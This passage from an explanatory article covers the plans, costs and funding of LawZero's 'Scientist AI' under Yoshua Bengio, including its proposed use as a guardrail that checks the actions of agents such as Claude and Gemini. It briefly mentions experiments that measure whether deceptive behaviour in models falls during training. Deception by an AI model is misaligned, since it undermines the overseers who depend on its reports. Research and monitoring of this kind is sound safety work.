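Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training a current model of the same size, because it could use the same network designs and raw data. Adding a guardrail as large as the existing agent would roughly double the computing cost. The formal guarantees require training from scratch, which he estimates would cost billions of dollars at full scale.

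LawZero can't afford that. When Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours, before the July paper came out, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. He hoped that smaller experiments would persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-scale system.

He said LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He said it could also fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as training continues.

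Showing that the new training doesn't reduce ability may be difficult. Bengio said that most of the open models LawZero had tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little fine-tuning of any kind. He suspects that their developers fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop after Scientist AI training could therefore come from the new objective or from fine-tuning itself.

In the short term, LawZero planned to release the software that converts text into contextualized records and to build a small guardrail, possibly by fine-tuning an open model. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail to check the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini, with the first demonstrations due in 2027. Bengio expects the full agent to take longer, perhaps years rather than months.
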